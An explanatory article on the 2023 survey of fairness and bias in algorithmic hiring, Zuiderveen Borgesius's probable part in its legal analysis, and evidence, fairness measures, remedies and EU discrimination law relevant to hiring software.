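# Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and the Survey of Fairness in Algorithmic Hiring

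## The survey and Zuiderveen Borgesius's part in it

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to automate or assist decisions on finding, screening, selecting and evaluating workers. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), by Alessandro Fabris, Nina Baranowska and colleagues, surveys research on where discrimination in such software comes from, how to measure it, how developers try to reduce it and what the law requires. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, one of its eight authors, is professor of ICT and law at Radboud University in the Netherlands and works mostly on privacy and non-discrimination rights.

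Software that ranks CVs, or scores candidates on online tests and games, spread as the number of job applications grew. A corporate vacancy drew about 120 applicants in 2010 and more than 250 by the early 2020s, according to Radboud University's *New Horizon Europe project looks into discrimination in algorithmic hiring*. Employers and public employment services in Europe have adopted such software faster than the global average.

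The authors come from several fields. Fabris, the first author, is a computer scientist who was then at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany. Asia Biega, the last author, leads a research group on responsible computing at the same institute. Jorge Saldivar is also a computer scientist. Baranowska, Philipp Hacker and Zuiderveen Borgesius are legal scholars. Matthew Dennis is a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, and David Graus brought experience from the recruitment industry.

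They posted a first version in September 2023. The 54-page journal version, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues' *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), appeared in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in February 2025, and they last revised the preprint that June. The paper changed between versions. Fabris and Dennis's *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2024), a plain-language summary from February 2024, still listed only seven authors, without Graus, and treated the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, as a proposal. The EU adopted the act later that year.

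### FINDHR and the question of who wrote what

The survey came out of FINDHR (Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation), a project that the EU funded through its Horizon Europe research programme. "Intersectional" refers to discrimination that arises from a combination of traits. For example, a tool may treat both women and migrants acceptably on average but still discriminate against migrant women. Carlos Castillo of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona coordinated the project, which ran from November 2022 to January 2026, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Project “FINDHR”* (2022).

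The partners included university groups in computer science and ethics, two organisations that audit digital services, the staffing company Randstad, the online marketplace company Adevinta and two NGOs. The original plan, published on the EU's research database CORDIS as *Dealing with discrimination in algorithmic hiring*, also listed the European Trade Union Confederation as the workers' representative. The partner list in the project's first progress report, published on CORDIS as *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation* and covering the period to April 2024, omits the confederation.

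Radboud supplied the expertise in technology regulation, and Zuiderveen Borgesius led its part of the work. Under the plan, the lawyers were to analyse the tension between data protection law and anti-discrimination law. Testing whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority requires data on ethnicity, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of such data. Radboud was also to recruit a legal postdoctoral researcher. Baranowska, the survey's second author, held such a post in the same research hub, according to instructor biographies for a FINDHR course.

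The project also produced a benchmark for testing hiring systems before launch. By April 2024 more than 1,000 people had donated their data. The Barcelona team anonymised donated CVs and generated about 2,000 synthetic ones from them for the benchmark. Anna Gatzioura, who presented this work at the closing conference in October 2025, warned that synthetic CVs are only as representative as the originals. Since the donated data was mostly in Spanish, her warning matters for anyone testing a tool in, say, Poland.

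The Spanish job board InfoJobs built a dashboard that monitors its listings for discrimination, and a trial system that reorders candidates to make rankings fairer. *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (Maddii, 2025) is an account of a panel at that conference, written for one of the partner NGOs. It reports warm interest from the company's sales staff and clients but gives no figures on whether the reordering changed who got a job.

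Zuiderveen Borgesius moderated that panel, on which Biega spoke. He remarked that people from different disciplines use words such as fairness, discrimination and transparency to mean different things. In closing, he said that privacy and fairness conflict because there are good reasons not to collect certain data, but without that data people cannot always tell whether discrimination is happening.

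The survey contains no statement of who did which part, so Zuiderveen Borgesius's share of the work is unclear. His place near the end of the author list reflects the letter Z, since the six authors between Fabris and Biega appear in alphabetical order. There are some clues to his part, however. The section on EU law cites two of his earlier publications, a 2020 article on price discrimination and a 2023 article with Marvin van Bekkum on using sensitive data to detect discrimination by AI. *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, a ten-page primer for computer scientists and other non-lawyers, appeared in April 2024. He is its first author, and his three co-authors, Baranowska, Hacker and Fabris, all worked on the survey.

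He therefore probably helped to shape the legal analysis, but he should not be credited with all of it. Two other lawyers co-wrote the paper, Hacker has published widely on algorithmic discrimination, and authors may cite a colleague's articles in paragraphs the colleague did not draft.

### Two narratives about hiring software

Fabris and colleagues wrote the survey to move beyond what they see as a split in the literature between an optimistic view, in which software replaces biased recruiters, and a pessimistic one, in which software automates discrimination.

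The optimists have good arguments. Recruiters discriminated long before they had computers. Researchers who sent employers pairs of applications that differed only in the name or some other sign of group membership have repeatedly found that employers reply to some groups less often. A recruiter also tires, seldom records a reason, and cannot read the same CV afresh under a different name. A program can, so an auditor can run thousands of paired applications through it, change one detail and count how often the result changes. A developer who finds a fault can then correct it for every later applicant.

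The pessimists start from the same history. Developers often train hiring software on records of past decisions, such as who got an interview or a good appraisal. If those decisions were unfair, the software reproduces the unfairness, and a high accuracy score may only mean that its results match the old prejudiced decisions. The harm is greater when many employers buy the same product, because it can shut an applicant out of all their jobs, rather than the one job a hostile recruiter could deny, without the applicant or the employers noticing.

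FINDHR researchers interviewed affected job applicants in Albania, Bulgaria, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Serbia. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Tackling discrimination in AI hiring tools* (2026), well-qualified people who had applied repeatedly described feeling powerless and frustrated, and often received only automated rejections outside working hours. These interviews are good evidence of what automated rejection is like, but they cannot establish that a program made the decision or that a human recruiter would have decided differently.

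Optimists and pessimists disagree partly because optimists compare software with recruiters as they are, while pessimists compare it with a fair procedure. A tool could easily be less biased than the average recruiter and still discriminate. The authors think the important question is which types of algorithmic hiring are less biased, and better for society, than the low-tech alternatives, and they found that the literature had not answered it. Fabris and Dennis sound gloomier in their summary, writing that many recruitment tools are biased against poorer and historically marginalised groups. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether the tools are more or less biased than recruiters.

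### Where bias enters

"Hiring software" covers many products, and Fabris and colleagues sort them by the stage of hiring at which employers use them. There are four stages:

- **Sourcing** is the search for candidates. Software helps to write the advertisement, decides which users of a website see it, or suggests people for a recruiter to approach.
- **Screening** reduces the pool to a shortlist, typically with a program that reads CVs and ranks them against the vacancy.
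- **Selection** is the choice among those on the shortlist, by interviews, tests or games, some of which software scores.
- **Evaluation** is the assessment of people at work, for instance for a promotion. Its records can in turn become training data for tools at the earlier stages.

Research covers these stages unevenly. Fabris and Dennis point out that the available datasets describe sourcing and screening and neglect the other two.

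The survey lists more than twenty factors that are likely to produce bias at some stage, and groups them into three families. Institutional biases are habits and structures of employers and society. One is job segregation, in which men and women, or different ethnic groups, cluster in different occupations. A program that learns from current staff what a typical engineer or nurse looks like will therefore favour whoever already dominates the job. Another is elitism. A program that rewards degrees from prestigious universities also rewards the family background that helps people get into them.

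The second family consists of individual preferences that hide a general pattern. Work gaps are the clearest example. People interrupt their careers for different reasons, but women do so for children more often than men, so a model that gives lower scores for gaps puts mothers at a disadvantage. Job satisfaction can have a similar effect. If members of a minority are less content in a workplace that treats them badly, and leave sooner, a model that predicts how long a candidate will stay gives the next minority applicant a lower score. The word "preference" doesn't fit some of these cases well, since a parent without affordable childcare has not fully chosen a gap. The families overlap, and the same gap could also count as an institutional bias.

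Technology blindspots, the remaining family, arise from the tools. An advertising platform that optimises delivery shows a vacancy to the people predicted to click at the lowest cost, so the audience may be mostly male even though the employer wanted to reach everyone. Ableist technology works badly for people with disabilities. For example, speech and video processing often performs poorly for candidates with speech or vision impairments, so an automated interview can measure the impairment instead of the skill.

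This list shows how bias can arise, but not how often or how strongly each of the twenty factors operates. Some may matter very little in practice.

Many of the factors work through proxies, which are pieces of data, such as a postcode or a name, that indirectly reveal a protected characteristic. Protected characteristics are the traits on which EU law forbids discrimination in hiring: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Deleting the gender field from a set of CVs does not remove all information about gender, because the first name still reveals it, and a career gap or membership of a women's sports club may too. A model can also infer a trait from several details that reveal little separately. Deleting every proxy is not a simple solution, because some also carry information relevant to the job. For example, a language on a CV may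 reveal where an applicant's parents came from, but it may also be a skill the job requires.

To show how the factors combine, the authors invented a job seeker, JS, who is a migrant and a mother. She meets small disadvantages that add up, even if nobody decides against hiring a migrant or a mother. A platform may not show her a vacancy because it predicts that people like her will not click on it. If she does see it and applies, a ranking program may count the time she spent with a small child against her, and it may not recognise a foreign employer or university. In an automated interview, software may transcribe her accent badly.

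Disadvantages at successive stages of hiring compound. Suppose, for illustration, that members of one group are 10% less likely than other people to see an advertisement and apply, 10% less likely to be shortlisted if they apply, and 10% less likely to get an offer if shortlisted. Their chance of getting the job is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, times everyone else's. The total shortfall is about 27%, but an auditor who tests only the screening program would find a shortfall of 10%.

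### How the authors compiled the survey

The authors searched the literature systematically for only three parts of the paper, those on measures of fairness, methods of reducing bias, and datasets. An appendix describes the search. Statements in these parts about what researchers usually do, for example that one method is the most common, summarise a defined body of papers, so a reader can check them by repeating the search.

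The catalogue of bias factors is not based on such a search. The authors chose to list more than twenty factors, and another team could have listed fifteen or forty.

The legal part is a doctrinal overview, the usual method of legal scholarship. The authors read statutes, court rulings and commentary to work out which rules apply to hiring software. The overview's value depends on how well they interpret these texts and on whether the texts have changed since. It has no data on how often courts apply the rules to hiring tools or whether employers obey them.

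## What field studies and experiments show about bias in hiring tools

The best evidence of the size of the bias comes from experiments in which researchers send employers applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés in response to job adverts in Boston and Chicago. They reported in 2004 that résumés with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, with callback rates of roughly 9.7% and 6.5%. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

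Because the applications were otherwise equal, the name must explain the gap. But these experiments can't measure anything after the callback, since an invented applicant can't attend an interview. They also don't show whether a person or software rejected an application. Some companies in the later experiment, published in 2022, may have used software for the first sift, so its result can't be treated as a measure of human judgement alone.

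### Job adverts on Facebook

Facebook's software decides which people in an employer's chosen audience see an advert. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested whether this software skews who sees the advert even when the employer excludes nobody.

The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, including lumberjack, nurse, taxi driver and lawyer, with links to real vacancies. Each advert ran for 24 hours in five versions, which had different pictures but the same bidding strategy and target audience. Facebook tells advertisers the gender of the people they reached but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to help build the audience.

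In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job adverts, 85% female for supermarket cashier adverts, and 75% Black for taxi job adverts. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain these differences, because all the adverts competed for the same people at the same time.

In a further test, the researchers made the pictures in adverts 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. The audience was still about 60% male when the hidden picture showed a stereotypically male subject, against about 45% when it showed a stereotypically female one. Users can't react to a picture they can't see, so the difference very probably arose because Facebook's software classified the images and predicted who would be interested. The advertiser's budget also affected who saw an advert. Identical adverts reached audiences that were more than 55% male on a very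 low budget and less than 45% male on a high one, probably because other advertisers bid more for women's attention.

This is strong evidence about these adverts on Facebook at that time, but as Ali and colleagues point out, it doesn't give a figure for job adverts in general. They measured who saw an advert, not who applied or got the job.

### Language models as screeners

Fabris and colleagues discuss large language models only briefly. These models, the technology behind chatbots, can now read a résumé and recommend whether to interview the candidate. Two recent experiments tested them on this task with paired résumés.

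Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models from eight developers on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, matched to about 6,000 real US vacancies. The profiles in each pair differed only in the candidate's name. The models judged one candidate at a time, answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. Across all 24,024 pairs, the "yes" rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-named candidates.

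Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

The researchers suspect that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models caused the reversal, but they did not test this, and their evidence of the earlier pattern comes from a single model. Their comparison with the 1.6-point gap among real employers is also unreliable. A recruiter has few interview slots, whereas a model that assesses candidates one by one can approve any number of them, so a two-point gap may mean something quite different in the two settings.

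Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models that show little bias in simple tests also show little in realistic conditions. They used real résumés from the IT sector, varied the signals of race and gender, and always told the model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four openly available models showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than about 2%. The researchers then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6% to 9% in the same direction.

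When the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which one model had changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender was changed. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender, so an employer who checked the stated reasons would not have found the problem.

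The survey mostly explains why hiring software would disadvantage women and minorities, by copying past prejudiced decisions. That explanation fits the results for GPT-3.5-turbo but not for its successors. It may still fit tools that employers train on their own hiring records, which neither experiment tested. The survey also describes careful prompt wording as a simple and effective remedy for gendered language in model-written reference letters, but Karvonen and Marks show that such instructions are unreliable for screening.

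Both experiments compared only Black with White and male with female candidates, using American names or colleges, so their results are of limited use in Europe. A Dutch employer, for example, can learn nothing from them about applicants with Turkish or Moroccan names.

### AI interviewers

Field experiments with real applicants can follow them past the callback stage. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) studied a company that used an AI voice agent to conduct job interviews. The jobs were in entry-level customer service in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). The company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applicants to the AI, a human interviewer or a choice between the two, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Human recruiters made the final decision in every case.

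Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and they were no less productive. This is good evidence that an AI interview can work for employers and applicants on average, but an average doesn't show whether women and men gained equally. Jabarian told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that in a survey of the applicants, those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination half as often. The survey measured how applicants felt they were treated, and people often can't tell why they were turned down.

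An AI interview may also change who applies. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two experiments at the recruitment platform micro1, which employs two of them. Recruiters made better shortlists with the AI's interview reports. In the first experiment, 46% of the people on those shortlists passed a final interview with a manager who didn't know how they had been chosen, against 29% of those shortlisted from résumés. But three quarters of the applicants invited to the 30-to-40-minute AI interview didn't complete it. Gender, education, experience and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

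Another experiment found a clearer difference between women and men. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned about 3,000 applicants for US tech jobs to different procedures. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would score cut the number who continued by about 53%, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most, according to Aka and colleagues' summary. Applicants may have disliked talking to a camera more than being scored by an AI. Human recruiters' assessments in the same experiment showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not. A tool can therefore assess applicants more evenly than a person does and still leave an employer with fewer women to choose from.

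The survey gave a more hopeful account, citing earlier work by three of the same researchers. It said that using an algorithm could in itself make vulnerable candidates less likely to stay away. The newer result suggests that this depends on what the applicant has to do.

### Measuring a gap

An employer that wants to check its own tool usually can't run an experiment, so it has to compare outcomes for the people who applied. The most popular measure in the research is the selection-rate ratio, which the survey calls disparate impact. It is the lowest selection rate of any group divided by the highest. If a tool shortlists 60 of 200 men (30%) and 18 of 100 women (18%), the ratio is 18/30, or 0.60.

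Under the 80% rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a practice puts a group at a legally relevant disadvantage. The rule comes from non-binding guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination. The tool in the example fails, and would have had to shortlist 24 women to pass. The two groups' callback rates in Boston and Chicago, 6.5% and 9.7%, give a ratio of about 0.67 and would fail too. A tool can pass the rule even if names affect its results. For example, if it selected 30% of the favoured group, a gap of 2.12 percentage points would give a ratio of 0.93.

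Fabris and colleagues attribute the rule's popularity to its simplicity and its appearance of legal authority, and note that courts in the US and the EU consider more than the numbers. The ratio is also the same whichever group is worse off. The language-model results give practical importance to the question of whether an advantage for a historically disadvantaged group should count as equally unfair, which Fabris and colleagues say fairness researchers seldom acknowledge.

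The ratio does not account for qualifications, which may differ between the men and women who applied. The true-positive-rate difference accounts for them by comparing the share of qualified people in each group who make the shortlist. In the example, suppose 80 of the men are qualified and the tool shortlists 48 of them, or 60%. Suppose 30 of the women are qualified and it shortlists 15, or 50%. The difference is 10 percentage points. A qualified woman has a worse chance than a qualified man, but the disparity is smaller than the ratio of 0.60 suggests, because a larger share of the men were qualified.

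The measure's weakness is that the label "qualified" usually comes from past ratings by recruiters or managers. If they wrongly marked down ten capable women, none of whom made the shortlist, then 40 women were qualified and the tool found only 15 of them, or 37.5%. The true difference is 22.5 percentage points, but the employer's records still show a difference of 10. The measure therefore misses the same prejudice that the tool may have learned.

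### Tests of two remedies

Developers of hiring tools most often try proxy reduction, which means removing or weakening information that reveals a protected characteristic. One way is to train a second model to predict each candidate's gender from the remaining data, delete the information that contributed most to its predictions, and repeat. Another is to train the hiring model so that its internal representation of a candidate no longer reveals the candidate's gender. Vendors such as Pymetrics and HireVue have used proxy reduction when a tool failed the 80% rule before launch.

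The survey covers tests of removing revealing information about candidates, most of them small or artificial. Booth and colleagues (2021) recorded 733 students in mock video interviews, had research assistants rate how employable they seemed, and trained models to predict the ratings. Deleting the features that most revealed gender made it harder to guess, but improved the selection-rate ratio only for models that had been very unfair. Hemamou and colleagues also used video, and trained a model to discard information that could identify a candidate's face. This made very unfair models that relied on the picture fairer, but had limited effects on fairer models that relied on words or sound. In a related test on text, Hemamou and Coleman reduced the difference in true positive rates for gender but not for ethnicity, where the difference had been smaller from the start.

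The pattern makes sense because hiding gender stops a model from using it as a shortcut but doesn't correct biased ratings or remove real differences in experience. When a gap is small, these may account for most of it. The studies used ratings of mock interviews, online clips and short biographies instead of real hiring decisions.

Karvonen and Marks tested a newer form of proxy reduction. They located the directions in a language model's internal activity that distinguish Black from White and male from female candidates, and shifted every candidate to the midpoint. In the realistic tests, this brought gaps below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network. These results are better than those of the older studies, but the problem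 was easier because the résumés were identical apart from the demographic clue. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

The alternative is re-ranking, which reorders a finished list so that groups reach a chosen share of the top places. The best-known method is DetGreedy, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, all then at LinkedIn, describe in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019). DetGreedy fills the list from the top. At each place it checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum, which is its target share times the number of places so far, rounded down. If so, the place goes to that group's best-scoring candidate. Otherwise the place goes to the best-scoring candidate from any group that has not yet reached its maximum, which is the same figure rounded up.

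Suppose women should fill at least a third of the places in a ranking, and the two top scorers are men. Both men keep their positions because the minimum number of women in the first two places is zero. At the third place the minimum rises to one, so the best-scoring woman gets it even if a third man scored higher. The fourth place is open to either gender again.

LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked lists. In each search, a gender's target share was its share of all candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. The proportion of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 places, the under-represented gender went from roughly 77% of its target share to 99%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly.

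This is by far the largest live test in the survey, and it shows that lists can be made fairer without putting recruiters off. But LinkedIn tested its own product and counted messages instead of hires. Its target also depends on the search criteria, so if a recruiter asks for something that few women have, the "fair" list will contain few women. The method also requires data on every candidate's group. Obtaining that data can be legally difficult, as can reordering the list.

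Geyik and colleagues proved that DetGreedy always meets the minimum shares with up to three groups, but it can miss them with four or more, such as the four combinations of two genders and two ethnic groups. They offered variants that handle more groups, but the people these rank at the top have somewhat lower scores.

FINDHR, the EU project behind the survey, has since worked on this problem. Clara Rus, a PhD candidate at the University of Amsterdam, assessed which fairness methods can be used in recruitment and developed ranking methods for people who belong to several minority groups. The project also released tools and guidelines, but the University of Amsterdam's announcement includes no measurements of how well they work. LinkedIn's older test is therefore still better evidence of what re-ranking does in practice.

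### Missing data and the survey's advice

Researchers can only test for bias where they have data. Of the 20 datasets that Fabris and colleagues found in the research on fair hiring algorithms, eleven cover sourcing, eight cover screening, and one, which IBM invented for demonstration, covers staff evaluation. None covers selection. The experiments with AI interviewers have begun to fill that gap, since they follow people to a final interview or a job offer.

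The gaps in protected characteristics are worse. Most of the datasets record gender, nearly always as male or female, and six record race or ethnicity, often guessed from a photo or a CV. None records disability, religion or sexual orientation, so it is unknown whether a method helps blind or Muslim applicants, for example. The claim that a method "reduces bias" therefore usually means that it narrowed a gap between men and women, most often in English-language data.

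The survey advises practitioners to use several measures, because each misses something. An employer could, for example, combine the selection-rate ratio with a comparison of the salaries that men and women end up with. The survey also recommends looking at who applies and following candidates from the shortlist into the job. The experiment on US tech applicants shows why the applicant pool matters. If an interview format drives away many of the women and the tool then shortlists the rest at the same rate as men, the ratio is still a perfect 1.00, because it doesn't count the women who left.

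The survey's strongest warning is about video. In several studies, models that analysed the picture produced larger gaps between groups than models that used words or tone of voice. A face reveals a good deal about race and gender, and there is no solid reason to think that facial expressions predict job performance. Several vendors have dropped this kind of analysis, and newer AI interviewers don't necessarily depend on it. For example, micro1's system rates skills from the transcript and a coding task.

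## When a hiring algorithm breaks EU discrimination law

If a hiring tool shortlists fewer women than men, its legality in the EU depends on what causes the gap and whether the employer can justify it. The size of the gap alone doesn't determine whether the tool is lawful. EU law has no separate definition of discrimination for software, so Fabris and colleagues apply the general rules. Most of these are in directives, which each member state must write into its own law.

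Three directives cover hiring. The Racial Equality Directive (2000) prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin. The Employment Equality Directive (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and the Recast Gender Equality Directive (2006) covers gender. The survey also lists the Gender Goods and Services Directive (2004), but that one protects customers. Member states may go further. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues note in their primer, for example, that French law also protects economically vulnerable people and Austrian law covers social standing.

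Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on the basis of a protected characteristic. A company that announces it won't recruit people of a certain ethnicity does this, and so does a program that deducts points for ethnicity. A London medical school used such a program in the 1980s, as Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2022). An employee wrote it to imitate earlier admission decisions, which were biased, and the program gave women and non-white applicants negative weights.

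An employer can seldom defend direct discrimination, because the law allows only narrow exceptions. A women's clothing brand, for instance, may hire only women to model in its adverts. The exception for age is wider, though it isn't in the survey. The Employment Equality Directive lets member states permit different treatment by age if it is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, such as an employment policy goal.

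Indirect discrimination has three elements:

1. A practice looks neutral.
2. It puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others.
3. The employer has no objective justification, which would require a legitimate aim and appropriate and necessary means of achieving it.

The survey's example is an employer that rejects every application with spelling errors. Suppose people with an immigrant background make more of these errors. The rule looks neutral because it doesn't mention origin, but it puts these applicants at a disadvantage. A cleaning company can't justify the rule, because people who misspell words can still clean well, so the company discriminates illegally. A law firm may use the same rule, since lawyers write precise documents for a living, even if it rejects most applicants with an immigrant background. The same screening software could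 therefore be legal for one customer and illegal for another.

Indirect discrimination depends only on the effect of a practice, so an employer can't escape liability by proving that it didn't know what its software was doing. US law requires proof of intent for disparate treatment, its counterpart to direct discrimination, but not for disparate impact, which resembles indirect discrimination.

An employer also cannot escape liability by blaming the vendor. A rejected applicant can sue the employer that used the tool, and the employer can then try to recover its losses from the developer. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), the Dutch equality body, takes the same view in its guidance for employers, *Recruiter of computer?*, and warns them that they are responsible even if an algorithm discriminates by accident.

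### What counts as a justification

The survey cites Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2020) for the three elements. The article also contains the example of the clothing brand, and it applies the test to an imaginary online bookshop whose prices turn out to be 20% higher in streets where mostly Roma live. It explains what each element requires in much more detail than the survey does.

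Its main precedent is *Chez*, a 2015 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters six metres above the ground in districts where many Roma lived, and at 1.70 metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and theft. A woman who lived in one of these districts but was not Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter. The court held that the Racial Equality Directive protected her too, and that a disadvantage need not be serious to count. By the same reasoning, an applicant without a migration background could complain about a tool that lowered her score for living in a migrant neighbourhood.

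Justification is the least predictable part of the test. The employer has to prove it, starting with a legitimate aim. Courts usually accept business aims. In *Achbita* (2017), where a company had dismissed an employee for wearing an Islamic headscarf, the Court of Justice accepted that wanting to appear neutral to customers was legitimate in principle. In his 2020 article, Zuiderveen Borgesius left open whether higher profit would also qualify. By April 2026 he thought a judge would probably accept it, according to the slides of his lecture *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions* (2026). An employer that wants competent staff should have little trouble showing a legitimate aim.

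The employer must then show that the practice serves the aim and that no less harmful method would work as well. The harm must also be proportionate to the aim. The survey's answer about the law firm is too quick by this standard, because a court could ask why the firm doesn't set shortlisted candidates a writing test, or let them use the spelling checker they would have at work.

The primer also describes a real case in which the justification succeeded. In 2014 the Dutch equality body examined the life insurer Dazure, which set premiums partly by postcode. People in poorer areas paid more because they die younger on average. The equality body found that this disadvantaged people with an immigrant background, who more often have low incomes in the Netherlands. But two academic experts confirmed that income predicts life expectancy, and the equality body concluded that no equally practical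 alternative existed and that the harm was proportionate. Dazure could therefore keep setting premiums this way.

Few hiring tools are likely to have such good evidence behind them, because "employability" is often just a recruiter's rating, whereas insurers can count deaths. Fabris and colleagues ask whether a program trained on biased ratings can be an appropriate means, and whether inferring a candidate's motivation is a legitimate aim. They don't answer either question in general, but recommend comparing each tool with what would happen without an algorithm.

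### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

The survey treats rejecting applicants from a certain postcode as a neutral practice, which an employer could try to justify. The legal scholars Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth and the computer scientist Reuben Binns argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some algorithms that use proxies discriminate directly. If they are right, employers that use such algorithms lose the general justification defence, even if they have good evidence that the tool predicts job performance. The survey cites the article for the point that direct discrimination is hard to justify, but doesn't discuss its argument about proxies.

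EU case law gives the argument some support. In *Chez*, the Court of Justice described a neutral practice as one that relies on factors "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic". It had held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even though the employer's stated reason was not her sex. The journalist Jeffrey Dastin reported in 2018 that Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", a criterion that is hard to call neutral.

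Most proxies are less exact, since fathers take career breaks too and people of every origin live in most postcodes. A combination of proxies can come much closer. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a group defined by car model, postcode and years of birth, in which 90% of people have dark skin. The court's definition contains no percentage, so it is unclear whether 90% would make the group "equivalent" to a protected characteristic.

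A neutral-looking rule can also be direct discrimination if the employer's motive is discriminatory. Under *Chez*, a practice discriminates directly if the company introduced or kept it for reasons relating to ethnic origin. For example, an employer might use a postcode rule to hide its wish to exclude an ethnic group. Proof of such a motive can make the employer's position much worse. Without one, the rule may still be indirect discrimination, for which innocent intent is no defence.

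This reasoning is harder to apply to a model trained on biased recruiters' decisions. The model has no motive, and the employer may have had none either, yet the model may count the postcode against applicants only because recruiters used to reject people of a certain origin. Adams-Prassl and colleagues' argument is strong when a proxy matches a characteristic almost exactly. The survey's classification still seems the safer reading of the case law when the proxy is partial and the employer didn't choose it.

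### Why a good score is not a legal defence

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that EU law doesn't contain the figure computer scientists would like, a ratio or difference that makes a tool legal, because judges decide which groups to compare, how much disadvantage matters and what justifies it. Hilde Weerts and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) that developers can't turn the law into a decision tree.

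Fabris and colleagues take the same view of the 80% rule. In the EU, a tool may pass it and still cause a particular disadvantage, because under *Chez* the disadvantage does not have to be serious. Another tool may fail the rule because it checks for a qualification the job requires, and the employer may be able to justify that check.

Statistics can still serve as evidence under EU law. If they make discrimination likely, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a standard measure that would give judges comparable figures but leave the decision to them. Among people who are alike in relevant respects, it compares a group's share of the rejected candidates with its share of the accepted ones. This would help courts more than a fixed threshold, though someone would still have to decide which respects are relevant.

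### Is re-ranking lawful?

Re-ranking explicitly uses a protected characteristic. If it moves a woman into third place ahead of a man with a higher score, he loses the place because he is a man. That looks like direct discrimination unless it qualifies as positive action, the EU term for favouring a group to offset its disadvantage. Fabris and colleagues suspect that developers mostly stick to proxy reduction because they fear breaking this rule.

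They ask whether re-ranking is legal only if it equalises the chances of equally qualified candidates, and how much human assessment it needs. The answer matters in the earlier example of 200 men and 100 women, where the tool shortlisted 60% of the qualified men but only 50% of the qualified women, or 15 out of 30. Adding three qualified women would make the chances equal, but the tool would have to add six women to pass the 80% rule. If all six were qualified, a qualified woman would have a 70% chance of being shortlisted, against 60% for a qualified man, who could reasonably complain.

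The survey calls the law on positive action unsettled, but older rulings of the Court of Justice on jobs for women give some guidance. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer assessed each candidate individually and a man could still get the job on other grounds. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it ruled out automatically choosing a less qualified woman over a better qualified man.

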